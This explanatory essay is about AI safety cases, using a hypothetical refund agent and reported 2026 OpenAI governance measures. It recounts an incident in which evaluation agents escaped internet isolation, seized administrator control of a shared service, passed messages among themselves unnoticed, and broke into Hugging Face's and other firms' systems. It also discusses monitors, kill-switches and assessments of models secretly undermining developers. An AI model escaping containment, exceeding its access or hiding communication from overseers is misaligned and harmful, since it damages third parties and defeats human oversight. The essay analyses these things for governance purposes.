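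Requiring a perfect record at every stage would be very strict, because an agent that pays wrongly once in 10,000 tickets has only about a 46% chance of getting through the 7,700 trial tickets without an error. If an isolated fault at the supplier caused a failure and the agent needs no change, the shop could count the failure and continue. One failure in 8,000 runs gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.06%, or £59 a day at full volume.

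Some setbacks should automatically reduce the agent's freedom. Claude Code returns to manual approval if its automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The refund agent could go back to drafting refunds for a clerk if the nightly comparison with the supplier's records doesn't run, or if clerks start missing more of the planted errors.

Raising the cap to £500 needs separate evidence, because 8,000 small refunds are little evidence of how the agent handles expensive orders. The agent could propose the larger refunds while clerks decide them without seeing its proposals first. If the shop gets 100 such tickets a day and the agent's first 300 proposals are all correct, the shop still can't rule out losing £500 a day. The shop may reasonably decide to leave those refunds with the clerks.

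## Who must be satisfied, and before which step?

The shop has test results, restrictions and a plan for expansion, but somebody still has to decide whether they justify starting the agent at 50 tickets a day. A safety case can show that person how each result bears on the decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety cases, already common in aviation and nuclear power, may also be useful in governing the most capable AI systems.

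### A safety case for the refund agent

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claims. The argument is easy to leave out. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published AI safety framework for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks. If the shop wrote "300 clean tickets" under "refunds are safe", a reader would have to guess why tickets from quiet days should predict what happens on a busy day.

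The shop's main claim might be that this version can handle 50 tickets a day, with refunds of up to £50, and lose no more than £25 a day on average. Four smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No single refund above £50 goes out without a clerk's approval | The payment service itself refuses such refunds, whatever the model does | An engineer has tested every branch of the limit |
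| Fewer than 1% of tickets lead to a wrong payment | The trial tickets will resemble the tested ones | 300 live tickets, all matched with the supplier's records |
| A lost reply doesn't lead to a second payment | The refund tool sends the same key with every retry, and the service recognises it | None. Nobody has discarded a reply and counted the payments |
| Somebody stops the agent if payments go wrong | A nightly comparison finds the errors, and the person on call can switch off the refund tool | Planted errors and a practice run with the switch |

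The 300 live tickets don't supply the missing evidence, because the network probably never lost a reply while the agent was handling them. The third argument still sounds convincing, so a summary such as "extensively tested on live tickets" could easily hide that the evidence is missing.

A manager might still accept the gap for a two-week trial. If the network loses one reply in 5,000, the problem would occur about once every hundred days at this volume. But if a fault affected every reply for a day, all 50 customers could receive a second payment, costing up to £2,500 in total unless a daily limit stopped it. The manager could instead turn off automatic retries and send every timeout to a clerk. Somebody would then have to test that the tool stops after a timeout.

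The document remains useful after launch. In AISI's example, an incident team consults a safety case to decide whether existing safeguards can deal with a newly published jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions). Similarly, if the shop's supplier began keeping keys for less time, the engineers could see at once that the third claim needed new evidence.

### What established safety practice asks for

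Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries later adopted them. As Feakins and colleagues describe the practice, engineers first list what could cause harm, then estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. They remove the causes they can and reduce the risk from the others. They keep a log of the remaining risks and update the case from early design until the system is retired.

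A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or reduce it further. In Britain, the standard is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the owner may stop when the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the possible loss is £2,500, an afternoon spent testing lost replies would probably not be grossly disproportionate.

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the practice behind it. They mainly object that safety cases for AI concentrate on the moment of deployment, when a developer argues that a model is safe because tests have found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers test engines against bird strikes, but they also rely on design decisions made years earlier. A document written only to justify a finished product can become what safety engineers call "paper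 safety", a bureaucratic exercise in approving whatever already exists.

For the shop, this means recording why the refund tool creates the payment key instead of leaving it to the model, and why the agent can email only the address on the order. Both design choices reduce risk even in untested situations.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases are bad for people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. I think both are right about the danger, because a team that must argue for safety will tend to look for supporting evidence. A document that shows missing evidence as an empty cell at least makes this harder. But the example Feakins and colleagues give is only an illustration, so it can't show that developers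 who follow their approach make better decisions. They also concede that many quantitative methods from older industries may not work well on systems as unpredictable as large AI models.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's July 2026 incident began during testing, before any decision about release. To measure its models' full ability to attack computer systems, the company switched off some safeguards and relied on isolation from the internet to prevent harm.

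According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had got around that isolation by 26 May through a flaw in a shared service that supplied them with software. An internal team noticed disallowed internet access around then. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. The staff on call traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that the run didn't need to stop.

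On 4 July, the agents used the shared service so heavily that it became unavailable. The next day, investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. A day later, agents were reaching the internet again through a previously unknown flaw.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems while trying to solve their test problems. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and began containing it the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also accessed other companies' systems, including those of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company.

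The fix in early July dealt with the known route but left in place the assumption that isolation would hold. The agents had also been leaving one another messages in the shared service since May, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about this or understand its importance when they dealt with the outage.

OpenAI had monitoring that could have helped, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had concentrated it on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not applied it to every run with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes from retrospective testing that the safeguards in the company's products at the time would have prevented the incident. Outsiders can't easily check that conclusion, but if it is right, OpenAI's tests were more dangerous to other companies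 than its products were.

A review before launch would have come too late. OpenAI might never have done one, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it had no plans to release.

### Gates before testing and internal use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards before release for models at the High threshold. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also reduce the risks sufficiently during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

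- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused internal work with the model wherever the stricter security controls were not yet in place, and confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September. Uncertainty about the model's abilities was therefore enough to stop some work.

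The table combines requirements that OpenAI announced between August and November 2026.

| Before or during this step | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Training and testing with tools | Stronger isolation, no live internet access during frontier training, and monitoring for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Practical use by staff | A safety review of the model and its safeguards, then monitoring of all internal deployments that use tools |
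| Public release | Another safety review, covering the protections for wider access |

The review before internal use is a gate on alignment. OpenAI doesn't yet fully rely on a model's alignment during research, but has to rely on it more once staff give the model wider access. The company also has its strongest models try to escape the research environment to test whether the isolation still holds.

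Isolation must now hold through at least one failure. OpenAI designed the new network controls so that breaking into one job or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet. In July, a single shared service had provided a route to the internet.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected under the rules to pause the activity.

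This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, when the staff on call knew that the activity was real and where it came from, but still let the run continue. Under the new rule, explaining the activity is not enough, and the run can continue only if the alert is false.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that a later system, Control Room, can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction and refuses every request if it fails itself. But the 35 seconds start only after a person or monitoring system has decided to stop the job. If a team used the full time allowed at each stage, that decision could take about an hour. In that time, at full volume, the refund agent would handle around 83 tickets and could pay out roughly £4,200. The shop would do better to pause refunds as soon as an alert arrives and investigate afterwards.

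OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model output it checks. The shop's version, a program that compares payments with orders, would probably cost far less, but somebody would still have to answer its alerts at night.

The new arrangements have already had one real test. On 20 September, a model in training used a fault in the network settings to get limited internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the model contacted an outside chatbot and that OpenAI credits its monitor with finding this. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. The isolation had failed again, even after the summer's improvements, but a separate safeguard caught the failure, though one case can't show how often that would happen.

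### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model is rewarded for behaviour that scores well. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

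The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the proposed guidelines. Developers should:

- avoid rewarding models for cheating, and check training tasks for opportunities to do so;
- track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further work;
- attack their own isolation with models from the same training run;
- keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter;
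- pause a run automatically when a high-priority alert goes to the person on call.

The guidelines partly address the complaint that AI safety cases start too late, because they cover decisions made during training, when developers can still change what the model learns. They don't cover internal or external deployment, so someone still has to connect the training evidence to the product. Feakins and colleagues warn that making a separate case for each stage can miss how the stages affect one another.

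According to Raj, by November every OpenAI research job that ran a model as an agent needed a link to an approved safety case. This requirement is enforceable because Control Room checks whether a job has permission to continue. But it could become a formality if researchers attach the same approved case to every job without checking that its assumptions still apply.

### How three companies decide

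In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies for severe risks. The table compares three of them. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind entries are based on *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a summary of that year's policies.

| Company | Evidence or plan | Who approves or reviews it |
|---|---|---|
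| OpenAI | Tests of capabilities and safeguards, with a written justification for accepting the remaining risk | Leadership decides on the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decision |
| Anthropic | An "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from misaligned models and explaining how the company has reduced them | High-risk cases go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose directors |
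| Google DeepMind | A response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold | An internal body such as the AGI Safety Council |

The companies differ on what should happen when evidence is missing or inadequate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, treats a capability test result as the minimum a model can do, because users may later get more out of it. OpenAI has also treated a model as dangerous when it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. The framework has no equally clear rule for untested safeguards. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI may not deploy the model without further protection, but its own staff judge what is acceptable.

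Google DeepMind's process in the 2025 summary starts when a model reaches a threshold, so it depends on somebody testing the model in time. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under such a rule, a rival's progress can affect whether work continues, but it doesn't make the missing evidence less important.

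OpenAI's framework requires the written justification to include foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. This requirement would also work well for a much smaller organisation. The shop's approval could lapse if the model changes, the supplier alters its treatment of keys, or the agent gets a new tool. A manager who returns from holiday to find the agent handling 500 tickets a day could then check whether anybody had approved that volume.

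The shop can't use a developer's approval in place of its own. OpenAI's framework covers harms such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The refund agent could pay the wrong customers every day without coming near that threshold.

### What the law adds

OpenAI uses the same framework to meet duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework applies to models the company has deployed externally, and to some internal uses where a model might evade oversight. This focus on external deployment fits the Hugging Face incident poorly. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the damage.

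The EU AI Act will also require providers to test systems it classes as high-risk, including some used for hiring or credit decisions, before putting them on the market. According to the National Law Review, an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. These duties probably don't apply to a refund agent, but if the shop also let the agent decide which customers could buy on credit, it would need legal advice before launch.

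In the United States, OpenAI and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. A binding rule could stop a developer from lowering its standards under competitive pressure, but someone would still need enough access to check compliance.

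### Who checks the developer?

A developer that sets the thresholds, builds the tests and judges the results has an incentive to pass itself. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, but the decision not to stop the evaluation on 27 June shows how insiders can become too comfortable with a warning.

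OpenAI can reply that its own staff know the models best and have sometimes decided against its commercial interests, as when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra and twice paused training. But those decisions don't show that staff refuse often enough.

Outside evaluators can help with this. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that two independent research firms published their own findings on the July incident. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for longer assessments inside the company. The details below come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

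| Assessor | What it will examine | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | To publish what employees say, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
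| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It has six weeks and can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assignment resembles a small safety case. A team of six has four months to assess four claims: training did not encourage models to undermine their developers, strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, models haven't attempted it during internal use, and their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The last claim affects how far the others can be trusted. It may also be the hardest to support, because GPT-6 Astra's reasoning revealed less than its predecessor's.

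Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors have no access to Slack, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None of them is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also objected that the arrangement would make it easy to hide information. Their conflict with the company is a reason to check their claims, but they had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident and knew how such access worked in practice.

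OpenAI says it has to balance access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. Some of the terms protect that independence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would know that something was missing even if they couldn't find out what.

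I think these assessments are a clear improvement on self-reporting, particularly where outsiders can choose their own tests. But a six-week review of test quality can't show that every later release is safe, and OpenAI's leadership still makes the decision. A stronger arrangement would let an outside body check decisions against the written rules, including staff decisions not to stop a run.

The shop can easily separate these roles. The engineers who built the refund agent could write the safety case, and a colleague from another team could try to break it, starting with the lost reply. The finance manager, who will have to explain any missing money, could then decide whether to launch. She should be able to refuse without the engineers' agreement.
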